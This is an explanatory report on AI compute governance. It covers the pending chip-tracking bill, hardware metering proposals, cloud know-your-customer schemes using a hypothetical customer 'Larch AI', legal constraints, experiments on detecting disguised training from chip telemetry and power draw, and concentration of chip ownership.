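The bill was not yet law in early December 2026. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a move to add it and two other export-control bills to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill. By October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defense bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signaled support for the chip measures for the first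 time (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). The next day, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that his was the last approval congressional leaders needed to attach the measures. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the tracking requirement has a good chance of becoming law. Negotiators could still change its deadlines before they release the final text.

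The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives "never put anything in writing" but reacted to the technical proposals with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions about this.

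In MIT Technology Review's view, Nvidia said more in the private remark than it ever had publicly. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the bill, nevertheless quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop", and says prototypes already run on H100s. The trade associations want global testing before any mandate. The Center for AI Safety calls this a Catch-22 because widespread testing is unlikely without a mandate.

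The association has a stronger case for calling chip tracking "untested" than for calling it "infeasible". Nobody has operated a ping system across millions of chips whose owners were trying to defeat it. But the bill as drafted also accepts facility inspections and company attestations, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), and both are clearly possible. It is still uncertain how many smuggled chips any of these methods would catch.

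### Hardware that does not exist yet

Location is the most basic information a chip could report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 proposed mechanisms into four levels of readiness: deployable now, near-term, needing research and development, and speculative. Cloud companies' billing records and coarse monitoring of a building's electricity use are deployable now. Customer identity checks are near-term, mainly because a customer can split its work among several cloud companies.

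Chips that count their own operations still need research and development. Such a meter would be valuable because it would replace a developer's own claim about training compute with a measurement. Ansari describes three ways to build one:

- **Many small locks.** Up to 10,000 security blocks spread across the chip would each hold a usage allowance that shrinks as the chip works. At fewer than 40,000 transistors each, they would take up less than 1% of an H100. An attacker would have to defeat many blocks, but they lie exposed across the chip's surface.
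- **One guard processor.** A second processor in a tamper-proof enclosure would watch everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. Engineers could protect one enclosure more easily, but an attacker who got through it would defeat the whole system, and nobody has published what it would cost in speed.
- **Existing counters.** The H100 already counts its operations and data transfers. Using these counters would be cheapest, but Nvidia built them for finding faults, and an owner can reach them through the chip's firmware.

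Ansari favors the existing counters for domestic rules in the near term, where cloud companies cooperate, and guard processors where the regulator needs more assurance. He cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop metering fully, and that metering would take another four years to spread widely enough. If work began in January 2027, useful coverage would arrive between mid-2032 and early 2035. The mechanisms an international treaty would need most, including meters and cryptographic proof of how a model was trained, are the least mature. Chipmaking could become less concentrated in the meantime, and then agreement from a few companies would no longer be enough.

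The most intrusive proposals would let someone outside the data center stop a chip from working. O'Gara and colleagues describe offline licensing, in which a chip operates only while it holds a valid digital license. Foster plans to introduce a bill next year that would require a license to operate advanced chips, according to Newsroom America. Nvidia's security chief, David Reber Jr., has written that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips*. This objection is weaker against a location check, because someone who took over the system would learn where chips were but could not switch them off.

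O'Gara and colleagues also see a potential benefit for chip sellers. If governments could trust location reports, they would have less reason to extend export controls to countries that are neither adversaries nor close allies. That trust would depend on how well the chips resist tampering, and tamper resistance is an open research problem, especially when the attacker is a state. Ansari thinks it would be enough for tampering to leave evidence, as it does under the seals and inspections of nuclear safeguards.

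### Where tracking breaks

Millions of chips were in use before any registry began. Their owners can install location software, as some of Nvidia's customers have, but nobody can add a secure meter to a finished chip. These chips will make up a shrinking share of the total. If the world's AI compute grew by a factor of 4.1 a year, as Kumar and Manning projected, chips that predate a registry would provide about a quarter of the total after one year and 6% after two, even if none wore out. They would still be numerous enough to be useful. One percent of the compute sold by the end of 2025 is equivalent to 200,000 H100s, which, at a third of their rated speed, could perform as much computation in about six weeks as was used to train Grok 4.

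Resale creates a different gap. The committee's text covers chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country, so an older chip could come under the rule when its owner sells it abroad, but a chip that stays in the same foreign building might never be covered. Smugglers, who already move chips into China, have no reason to report a sale, and the registry's operator would discover the loss only through a failed ping or an inspection. The bill does not cover chips that stay in the United States, so it would add little to what a regulator knows about the leading frontier developers, most of which are American.

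Even a perfect registry would record where chips are but not what they are used for. Two identical servers in the same Malaysian data center could reply equally quickly to every ping while one was used to handle a bank's customer inquiries and the other to train a frontier model for a developer on another continent. To tell them apart, a regulator would have to ask the company that rents out the servers.

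## Cloud companies as gatekeepers

A company that rents out servers knows who pays for them, how many chips each customer has and how long the chips have been running. *Governing Through the Cloud* proposes four roles that use this knowledge for every "compute provider", a term that covers cloud companies and firms such as Meta that run large data centers mainly for themselves. A developer therefore could not avoid the rules by calling its use of chips internal.

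| Role | A possible duty | What providers can already do |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protect customers' models from theft | Keep out most opportunistic attackers, but not well-funded state hackers |
| Record keeper | Keep usage records for each large customer and hand them over when the law requires it | Nearly all of this, since they keep such records to run their business |
| Verifier | Check that a customer who declared several small training runs is not carrying out one large one | Check identity, estimate total compute and probably recognize large training runs, but not inspect code or data |
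| Enforcer | Deny compute to a developer who lacks a required license | Close an account, but not block one particular model |

A cloud provider counts the chips and hours each customer uses so that it can bill for them. It also has the customer's name, billing address, payment details and the network addresses the customer connects from. Its engineers monitor electricity use and traffic between servers to keep the equipment working, but they normally have no access to the customer's code, training data or model.

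A regulator using these records would be more certain of how much compute a customer used than of who the customer was. A customer can give a false name or disguise its location, but it can hardly change the provider's own count of rented chips.

### One customer from application to suspension

A know-your-customer (KYC) scheme turns these roles into a procedure. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed one for customers whose use of compute passes a threshold. For example, a hypothetical company, Larch AI, might ask a cloud company for 20,000 H100s for 90 days, under a law that sets the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP.

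The cloud company's sales staff negotiate orders of that size in advance, so they can start the checks before Larch gets any chips. They collect proof of incorporation, a tax number and the names of directors and board members. They also ask who Larch's beneficial owners are. Under the American definition that Egan and Heim use, these are the people who exercise substantial control over a company or own at least 25% of it. The cloud company then checks the answers against government registries, sanctions lists and export-control lists.

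Ownership is the hardest part to check. If five investors each owned 20% of Larch, all of them would fall below the 25% threshold, and the cloud company would have to find out whether one of them controlled Larch in some other way.

Larch must also state how it will use the chips. It answers that it will run a finished model for paying customers. The cloud company records this answer but can't easily confirm it.

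Once Larch starts work, the cloud company counts chip-hours. At its rated speed, an H100 performs about 7.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour, so 10²⁶ FLOP takes at least 14 million chip-hours. Larch uses 480,000 chip-hours a day. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold. Larch would reach those levels on days 15 and 24, and the threshold on day 30. If the checks were still incomplete then, the cloud company would cut Larch off.

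This count overstates the size of any model Larch is training. If its chips ran at a third of their rated speed, Larch would have performed only about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP by day 30. Experiments and false starts also use compute, and Egan and Heim note that a developer's total use can be two to four times that of the training run. Some customers would therefore go through the checks for models well below the threshold. There should be few such customers, because Egan and Heim expect most to use either far less compute than the threshold or far more.

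Under this scheme, the cloud company would keep records on every customer above the threshold but report only those that fit a high-risk profile defined by the government. Warning signs include unclear funding, directors with ties to a country of concern and large flows of data to such a country. Suppose that in the third week the cloud company sees Larch sending a lot of data to one of these countries, and Larch's usage looks more like training than inference. The cloud company reports this to a new unit in the Commerce Department, which can order the company to pause or end Larch's service.

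Larch could have avoided much of this attention by renting 10,000 chips from each of two cloud companies. On day 30, each would be issuing only its first warning. Egan and Heim want cloud companies to share information to catch such customers, though antitrust law may restrict exchanges between competitors. A cryptographic method called private set intersection would let two companies identify their shared customers without revealing the rest of their lists. The companies would find Larch this way only if it had used the same identity with both.

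### What governments have tried

The closest the United States has come to such a scheme is a draft rule that the Department of Commerce (2024) published in January of that year. The draft drew on two executive orders. One, from the last days of Donald Trump's first term, called for identity checks on foreign customers to stop hackers from renting American servers. The other, Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI, called for reports when foreign customers trained large models. Lu (2025) writes in *Compute Monitoring* that a report would have disclosed the existence of the training run and the customer's name, address, source of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers and network addresses.

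Unlike Egan and Heim's scheme, the draft would have required providers to identify every foreign customer, however small, but no American ones, which would have left out most frontier developers. According to *Governing Through the Cloud*, critics said that identifying all foreign customers would do little against hackers, harm privacy and make American cloud companies less competitive.

The reporting duty also applied only when a provider knew that a foreign customer was training a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Lu notes that it did not require providers to check. A provider that avoided finding out what its customers were training would therefore have had little to report.

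The proposal then stalled. Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, which removed the basis for the reports on AI training but left in place the earlier order behind the identity checks. The Department of Commerce had not finalized the rule by March 2025, and Lu still described it as a draft that fall. BIS has since acted on one kind of foreign customer. According to Morrison Foerster, its November 2026 rule requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" compute to companies based in China and certain other countries.

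A different approach makes the foreign buyer of the chips do the checking. Until January 2026, BIS presumed that it would refuse licenses to export chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for exporters who meet a list of conditions. Several of them concern the buyer's own customers:

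- The exporter must send BIS a description of the buyer's KYC procedures for keeping military, intelligence and weapons users from reaching the chips over a network.
- The exporter must list any intended cloud customers who are in, or whose parent company is in, Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela.
- A buyer that rents out the chips must not pass the parameters of models trained on them to anyone whom the license application did not name, unless BIS agrees.

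These conditions are about who uses the chips, and none requires anyone to count chip-hours or report a large training run. A civilian Chinese developer on the approved list could train a frontier model without any further notice to BIS. The conditions may help keep the chips from the Chinese military, but they add little to what a regulator knows about AI development.

They are also hard to enforce. BIS promises to routinely verify exporters' statements, but American officials cannot inspect a data center in China without Beijing's consent. *Governing Through the Cloud* notes that a 2017 Chinese law requires companies to assist the country's intelligence services when told to. Beijing could therefore order a Chinese cloud company to admit users it had promised to keep out. BIS's strongest sanction is to refuse the next license, which works only if BIS discovers the breach.

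### Lessons from banking

Egan and Heim modeled their scheme on banks, which must identify their customers, find out who owns them, watch their transactions and report suspicious activity to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). Egan and Heim cite an estimate that complying with financial crime rules cost institutions $40.7 billion in the United States and $274.1 billion worldwide in 2022.

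It also produces a very large number of reports. FinCEN received about 4.6 million suspicious-activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year. In a survey by the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group that favors lighter rules, 19 institutions said they had reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 suspicious-activity reports in 2017. Among those that kept track, a median of 4% of reports led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. This figure understates how useful the reports are, because investigators also search FinCEN's database without telling the bank.

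Compute providers should be able to avoid this flood if the threshold is high. Interconnected, a technology newsletter, contrasted the more than 4,000 banks in the United States with the handful of cloud companies that matter for AI. There are also few very large customers. Studying 50 of them a year, with one official spending a month on each, would take about four officials. By comparison, the White House's 2024 budget set aside $229 million for FinCEN, including money for 350 staff.

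A scheme covering every foreign customer, like the 2024 draft, would lose much of this advantage. Interconnected nevertheless favored checking identity over measuring compute, because a regulator would want to know about a terrorist group or a blacklisted company running even a tiny job. Both arguments are sound but serve different purposes. Screening names against a sanctions list is quick and can cover everybody, while finding out who is building frontier models takes detailed work on a few customers. Egan and Heim suggest light checks for all customers and thorough ones for those above the threshold.

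The tricks for avoiding detection are almost the same as in banking. When American banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000, customers began splitting their deposits into smaller ones, a practice called structuring that is now a crime. Larch's use of two cloud companies is the same trick. Shell companies can also hide the owners of compute as easily as the owners of money. Egan and Heim hoped that a rule that took effect in January 2024, requiring companies registered in the United States to disclose their owners, would help, but FinCEN exempted American companies from it in March 2025.

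Banking also shows that reporting rules achieve little without enforcement. Regulators barely enforced them from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp increase in reports.

The comparison with banks is weakest on what the gatekeeper can see and what happens to a report. A bank knows the amount of a payment, who sent it and who received it, which is often the evidence of the crime. A cloud company knows how much compute a customer used but has to guess what the customer produced with it. Police and prosecutors also have long experience with money laundering, which is a crime. Because training a large model is legal, an official who received a report about Larch would need to know enough about AI to judge whether anything was wrong. Egan and Heim acknowledge that no established body polices access to cloud compute, which is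 why they want a new unit in the Commerce Department.

### Conflicts of interest

The profit from a large customer can easily outweigh a small fine. At an invented price of $2 per chip-hour, Larch's 90-day contract is worth $86 million. A fine the size of the Bank of Boston's would be about 0.6% of that, so a cloud company that cared only about profit would take the customer and risk the fine. Contracts with the largest developers, such as SpaceX's with Anthropic, are worth far more.

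Some providers also have a stake in the developers they would monitor. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI. If Microsoft reported a violation that stopped an OpenAI training run, it could lose rental income and part of the value of its investment. *Governing Through the Cloud* warns that such ties create unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting. A provider might also be too quick to report a customer that competes with its own AI laboratory. Anthropic, for example, is a customer of Google and SpaceX and competes with both companies' laboratories.

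The usual reply is to make providers liable. A fine that grew with the value of the contract would make the violation unprofitable in Larch's case, provided the regulator had a fair chance of discovering it. If the cloud company expected to be caught one time in four, the fine would have to exceed four times the profit on the contract. But heavy liability gives providers a reason to refuse any customer who looks troublesome, and small foreign companies would probably be refused first.

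Cloud companies prefer safe harbors, which protect a company from punishment if it has followed set procedures. The industry group i2Coalition responded to the 2024 draft in *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), asking the Commerce Department to let providers rely on customers' own certifications about their AI models. It also asked for clear guidance on an exemption for providers with programs to deter abuse.

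A safe harbor could stop providers from filing thousands of pointless reports to protect themselves. Basing it only on a customer's signed certification would go too far, because a dishonest customer would sign whatever it needed to and the provider would have no reason to look further. It would be safer to protect only providers that had checked the certification against their own usage records and passed an outside audit.

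Audits are the most promising safeguard against collusion because they do not depend on the provider's good will. *Governing Through the Cloud* recommends spot checks, and extra scrutiny when the provider and developer are partners or the same company. An auditor could compare a provider's reports with a registry of the chips it had bought. If the provider owned 500,000 chips but could account for the use of only 400,000, it would have to explain the rest. The paper also suggests licensing providers, protecting whistleblowers and using antitrust law to limit the closest partnerships. Egan and Heim propose rewards for whistleblowers, like those Congress created for people who report money laundering.

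None of this removes the burden on newcomers that Cortés warned about. Interconnected noted that Microsoft and OpenAI had both promoted KYC for clouds, and it argued that the rules would strengthen the largest companies. A high threshold would spare smaller providers that cannot host a frontier training run, but a newcomer trying to win its first very large customer would still face the full cost of compliance.

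### Confidentiality and legal limits

Customers rent servers on the understanding that the owner will not read what is on them. Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024), in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, ask who would verify developers' claims, how the government would protect what it collected, and whether collecting it would violate privacy or expose trade secrets. They would limit collection to essentials, such as snapshots of the model's parameters or whether a training run had passed a compute threshold, and leave out the training data. Snapshots would reveal much more than a threshold check, because they could amount to copies of the model.

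KYC for American developers would probably need a new law. The emergency powers behind the 2024 draft apply only to dealings with foreigners. The Defense Production Act lets the government demand information from domestic companies for surveys of industrial capacity, but *Governing Through the Cloud* concludes that this falls short of continuous monitoring.

Reporting on foreign customers creates friction with their governments. The European Union's highest court has struck down two agreements on transferring personal data to the United States because they did not adequately protect Europeans' privacy. Privacy law is less of an obstacle when the customer is a company, since the EU's main data protection law covers individuals. Allies may also object on economic grounds. Bernabei and colleagues quote France's AI Commission as saying Biden's order would help in "reinforcing American dominance".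 One solution in *Governing Through the Cloud* is for the provider to report to the customer's own government, which would share some of the information with Washington.

The U.S. Constitution treats usage records and stored content differently. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, but in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) the Supreme Court held that it does not protect the telephone numbers a person dials, because the caller hands them to the phone company. Lu compares chip-hours and payment details to dialed numbers, and encrypted data and models to the conversation itself. No court has settled how this distinction applies to AI training in the cloud, but it fits the existing cases well.

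Ordering providers to search would be legally riskier than ordering them to report. The Fourth Amendment restrains the government, and a private company that searches on the government's behalf can count as its agent. Internet companies must report images of child sexual abuse that they discover. Several federal appeals courts have held that this duty does not make them government agents, because the law does not require them to search for the images. The 2024 draft did not require providers to search either. That made it easy to evade, but Lu believes it is also why the draft would have survived a Fourth Amendment challenge.

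The First Amendment limits what the government can make a company say. Courts generally allow rules that require businesses to disclose plain, undisputed facts if doing so isn't too burdensome, and a statement that a customer used 14 million chip-hours should qualify. The 2024 draft would have required providers to judge whether a customer's model could help hackers, and that opinion might not qualify.

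Encryption makes the conflict worse. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer confidential computing, which uses hardware to hide a customer's data from the cloud company even while the chips are processing it. A provider could not inspect a training run protected this way unless it built a way around its own protection.

Lu argues that forcing it to do so would probably be unconstitutional, because computer code can count as speech. This is the least certain of Lu's arguments, since courts distinguish code that expresses ideas from code that performs a function. In the best-known test, in 2016, the FBI demanded that Apple help it get into a suspected terrorist's iPhone, but the FBI paid a private company to break into the phone before a court could decide.

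A regulator who wanted to avoid these disputes would ask for little more than the customer's identity and its chip-hours. For Larch, the regulator would receive a company name, a list of owners and a total of 14 million chip-hours. It could not tell from this information whether Larch had used those hours to train a new model or to answer the public's questions with an old one.

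## What a data center can tell a regulator about the work it runs

A cloud company's record of chip-hours shows the most that a customer could have computed. To estimate what Larch actually computed, a regulator must also know how much of the chips' capacity Larch used. To find out whether Larch was training a model or running one, the regulator needs other evidence about the chips' behavior.

### Counting operations

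The basic formula for compute accounting is:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak speed × utilization × seconds

Peak speed is the largest number of operations a chip can perform in a second, and utilization is the share of that speed the work achieves. Suppose Larch trains a model on its 20,000 H100s for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. In 16-bit arithmetic, a common choice for training, an H100's peak speed is about 10¹⁵ operations a second, half its 8-bit speed. At 40% utilization, the total is:

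20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

A cloud company that counted every chip-hour at the full 8-bit speed would record 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the same work, five times as much.

Billing records give the number of chips and the time, but not the chips' peak speed or how much of it the work reaches. Peak speed depends on the number format, which the customer chooses. On Nvidia's older A100 chip, it ranges from 19.5 trillion operations a second in 32-bit arithmetic to 624 trillion in 8-bit. Real work also runs slower than the published peak. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, ran simple matrix multiplications on an A100 and reached 79% of its published peak in 16-bit arithmetic and 49% in 8-bit.

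These errors matter most near a legal threshold. The European Union presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP carries systemic risk, and its developer must notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Larch's run is so far above that level that its utilization would have to be below 6.5% for it to fall under the threshold. Biden's revoked order set the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, and Ansari notes that Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, recommended that the EU adopt the same figure. Small errors could determine whether Larch's run exceeds that higher threshold. The table shows the total for Larch's 20,000 chips in units of 10²⁵ FLOP, so any entry above 10 is over 10²⁶ FLOP.

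| Utilization | 90 days | 130 days | 150 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 5.4 | 7.9 | 9.1 |
| 40% | 6.2 | 9.0 | 10.4 |
| 45% | 7.0 | 10.1 | 11.7 |

If the run lasted 130 days, the regulator would have to know whether utilization was 40% or 45%. If utilization was 40%, the regulator would have to know whether the run lasted 130 or 150 days, and Larch could argue that three weeks of failed starts should not count.

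The European Commission's guidelines (2025) also allow an estimate based on the model's architecture, such as six FLOP per parameter per token. A regulator could compare this with the hardware estimate, but only the developer knows the number of parameters and tokens. Ansari found that compute rules had so far relied on developers' own figures, and that the EU, the United States and Britain all lacked an independent technical way to check them.

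A regulator can't reliably work out how much computation a data center has run from its electricity use alone, because some operations use more energy than others. In Kimpson and colleagues' measurements, the energy per operation varied by a factor of about 25, mainly with the number format. The same meter reading could therefore reflect a few operations that each use a lot of energy or many that each use little.

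Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much undeclared work a meter could miss on one A100 if the inspector also knew the number format of the declared work. In the worst case, it could miss work equal to 116% of the chip's capacity. (The figure can exceed 100% because they measured capacity in 16-bit operations and the hidden work could use faster 8-bit ones.) In a demonstration, they hid 41%. If that share held for Larch's 20,000 chips, which nobody has tested, the hidden work would come to 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, slightly more than the run Larch declared. Several further checks and assumptions reduced the worst case to 5.9%, but one of those checks requires a trustworthy reading of the chip's clock speed, which no deployable method provides.

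### Why training looks different from inference

During training, working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much computation as making the predictions. Inference skips that work.

In a large training cluster, the chips draw less power while they exchange their adjustments at the end of each step, about 30% less in one published model of data center power. This cycle of computing and exchanging repeats roughly once a second until the run ends. Chips that serve the public handle many requests that start and finish at different times, so their power use fluctuates without a steady rhythm.

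Most of this is hard to detect from outside the data center. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) notes that the heavy traffic between training chips stays on the data center's internal network, and that how much power a building draws does not show that it is doing AI work. A regulator would need readings from inside the facility, or at least a meter on its power supply.

The line between training and inference is also less clear than it used to be. In reinforcement learning, the model spends much of its time attempting tasks, which is inference, and updates its parameters in between. Developers also use finished models to write training text for new ones. The EU counts the compute used to generate such synthetic data toward a model's training compute, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. A monitor that correctly labeled this work as inference would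 give the regulator too low a total for training compute.

### Experiments on recognizing training

In April 2026, Ansari reported that classifiers had identified AI training with 95% accuracy in cooperative data centers, but that nobody had systematically tested them against operators trying to deceive them. Three experiments have since done so. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used readings that Nvidia chips already produce, such as power, temperature and memory use. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used a current probe clamped around a chip's power cables, where the operator's software could not alter the readings. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used the same kind of probe to check whether a chip was doing only the work its operator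 had declared.

| | Rahman and Tajdari, June | Gargiulo and Kulp, September | Kimpson, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nine Nvidia models, up to eight chips at once | One H200 | One H200 |
| Workloads | 867 training runs (421 of them disguised), 352 inference, 185 other | 510 ordinary training recordings, 680 disguised, 170 inference, 250 non-AI | 62 runs lasting 23.4 hours, including training, inference, idle time and non-AI work |
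| Main result | 98.2% accuracy | 97% accuracy on ordinary work | Flagged at least 99.9% of training |
| False positives | 3.06% | Part of the 3% error rate | 0.6% when generating text, 0.1% when idle |
| Disguises absent from the detector's training data | 92.2% detected on average, 43% for the hardest | At least 99% detected for three disguises, 48–88% for the fourth | At least 99.9% detected |

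Rahman and Tajdari's 98.2% figure includes disguised runs, but the classifier had been trained on other runs that used the same disguises. When they trained it only on ordinary work, detection was much worse, and the classifier missed one disguise every time. Once they added examples of a disguise to the training data, it caught every run that used that disguise. A regulator would therefore have to keep finding new disguises and retraining its classifier. It would also have to keep the classifier secret, because the 43% figure comes from a test in which the evader could study an earlier version.

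Even with a false-positive rate of 3%, most of the classifier's alarms can be false if most work in a data center is innocent. Suppose a cloud company checks 1,000 inference jobs and 10 hidden training runs. At Rahman and Tajdari's rates, the classifier would flag about 31 of the inference jobs and all 10 training runs, so about three-quarters of its alarms would be false. An inspector could investigate the customers behind all 41 jobs, but cutting them off on this evidence alone would be unfair.

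In the most encouraging result for frontier AI, the classifier caught at least 99.6% of disguised training spread over several chips, even when it had not been trained on examples of that disguise. Chips that train together have to communicate, which gives the classifier more evidence. But the largest test used eight chips, and a frontier training run uses tens of thousands. The tests also used only Nvidia chips, whereas Google trains Gemini on its own TPUs and Anthropic spreads its work over four families of chips.

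The method also requires readings that nobody has tampered with. A company that owns its chips can change what the monitoring software reports, which a customer renting chips from a cloud company normally can't do. Rahman and Tajdari assume that hardware will one day prevent such tampering. Until then, their classifier is better suited to checking Larch than Google or Meta.

An outside probe avoids this problem, but somebody has to install and guard it. Gargiulo and Kulp think inspectors would probably need to be on site continuously. They raised detection of their hardest disguise to at least 98% by adding a rule that checks for when the model's parameters change. They wrote this rule after seeing where the detector failed, so it may work less well against a disguise they haven't thought of.

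The disguises also cut training speed by 28 to 69% on the four models that were timed. If a large cluster slowed down as much, Larch's 90-day run would take 125 to 293 days, which would raise its rental bill and give an inspector more time to notice.

In Kimpson's approach, the inspector first records the chip's current while it does permitted work, and the monitor later raises an alarm when the current looks different. This requires no examples of training or of disguises. The monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden within declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds. The episodes lasted from five seconds to four minutes.

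It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for all but half an hour of that time. With so little data, the true rate during inference could be as high as six an hour. Even one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would produce about 2,300 an hour across Larch's 20,000 chips, so an inspector would have to monitor a sample of chips or look for alarms that occur on many chips at once.

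The recordings of permitted work are the weak point. When one set was incomplete, the monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarm on declared work, so the inspector would have had no sign of the problem. Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recordings and regularly test the monitor with training they run themselves. A real data center would also need many more recordings than this experiment, which used one small model with 168 million parameters.

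An alarm from this monitor means only that the work was undeclared. The alarm was on for 99.8% of the time the chip spent on undeclared non-AI work. The monitor also flagged training runs that discarded every update and so produced no new model.

A single meter on the building's power supply would be less intrusive than thousands of probes. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a meter that looks for training's once-a-second rhythm. With only two readings a second for five minutes, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The best disguise tested hid training in 73% of five-minute periods, but over a full day the method still caught 87% of the disguised runs. In a small training test, that disguise also required 93% more compute to reach the same result.

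These figures are less reliable than those from the three experiments because Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real facility and built the model of inference power themselves. Their method also identifies training by its rhythm, and some kinds of inference, such as processing a large batch of documents, could have a similar rhythm and be mistaken for training.

### Runs split across providers

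Recognizing training at one cloud company is not enough if Larch has divided its run among several. *Governing Through the Cloud* considers it fairly easy for a provider to connect pieces of a run in its own data centers, but much harder for anyone to connect pieces at different providers. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, are more optimistic. Their argument, which they first presented in 2025, relies on a procedure like this:

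1. Each provider compares its customers' jobs with three thresholds: total operations, operations per second, and the speed of the connections between servers. It treats a job that reaches any of them as possible training.
2. Providers report these jobs to each other or to a central body, using an identifier in place of the customer's name.
3. Whoever receives the reports adds up each customer's jobs. The sum includes jobs that ran one after another, and jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged a lot of data.
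4. If the combined operations or the average speed is too high, an inspector investigates.

For a legal threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, Seferis and Fist suggest screening individual jobs at 10²⁴. A customer would have to split a run into more than 100 pieces to keep each one below that level, and those pieces might still trigger the other two thresholds. Disguised jobs are less of a problem than in the experiments above, because a customer can add other activity to a job but cannot remove the operations that training requires.

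The weakness of this approach is that it would flag many innocent customers. Seferis and Fist would set the speed threshold so low that a frontier training run below it would take three or four years, and the model would be out of date by the time it was finished. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP spread over three years averages about 10¹⁸ operations a second, the 16-bit peak speed of only 1,000 H100s. The world had 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025, enough for more than 10,000 groups of that size. Seferis and Fist accept false alarms because they assume few companies can afford frontier training, but many more can afford 1,000 chips. A good workload classifier would help narrow the list of flagged customers.

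The procedure also needs nearly every large provider to share its records. If a developer split a run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP equally among five providers and one did not report, the records from the other four would total 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just under the threshold. Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training and that their governments will cooperate, and they call this political task the main challenge. The identifier must also be the same at every provider, which depends on KYC records that show when two customers have the same owner.

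Seferis and Fist reasoned through possible cases but did not try the procedure on real providers' records. They concede that it would fail if parts of a training run could proceed almost independently, with very little data passing between them. This possibility matters more as developers learn to spread training over many small sites.

Even if every provider shared its records and no classifier made a mistake, the regulator would learn only that Larch had trained a model and roughly how much compute the training had used. It would have to ask Larch what the model could do, what Larch had trained it on and whether anyone had tested it for dangerous abilities.

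## Smaller clouds and national computing projects

A regulator needs records from nearly all the large cloud companies to recognize a training run split among several providers. Getting those records is realistic if a handful of companies own most of the world's AI chips, but much harder if dozens do. Ownership is still very concentrated, but the remaining chips are spread among neoclouds, AI developers and government-backed projects.

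### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. An earlier Epoch AI post put their share at about two-thirds, up from roughly 60%. The difference probably comes from an error that Epoch AI (2026) corrected on April 15. It had counted about a million of Oracle's H100-equivalents twice, once under Oracle and once under "Other" owners. This double count would raise the world total from 20 million to 21 million H100-equivalents and lower the share of the hyperscalers, which own 14.2 million, from 71% to 68%.

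Companies rarely disclose how many chips they buy, so Epoch AI infers most of these figures. Nvidia has repeatedly reported that large cloud companies account for about half of its data center revenue. Epoch AI divides that revenue among the companies using analysts' estimates, then checks the results against each company's capital spending. It also allows for the hyperscalers' discount of 5 to 10%, which gets them 3 to 6% more chips than the average price would suggest. Google's and Amazon's holdings of the chips they design themselves are easier to estimate, because each company owned essentially all of its own chips through 2025. Those in-house chips raise the hyperscalers' overall share of computing power, since hyperscalers own only around 60% of the computing power from Nvidia chips.

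While this share was rising, Synergy Research Group's *Neocloud Market Forecast to Approach $400B by 2031* found that neoclouds were gaining share in the fastest-growing parts of the cloud market. Both findings can be right, because Synergy is describing the market for rented computing, whereas Epoch AI also counts the chips that Google and Meta use themselves.

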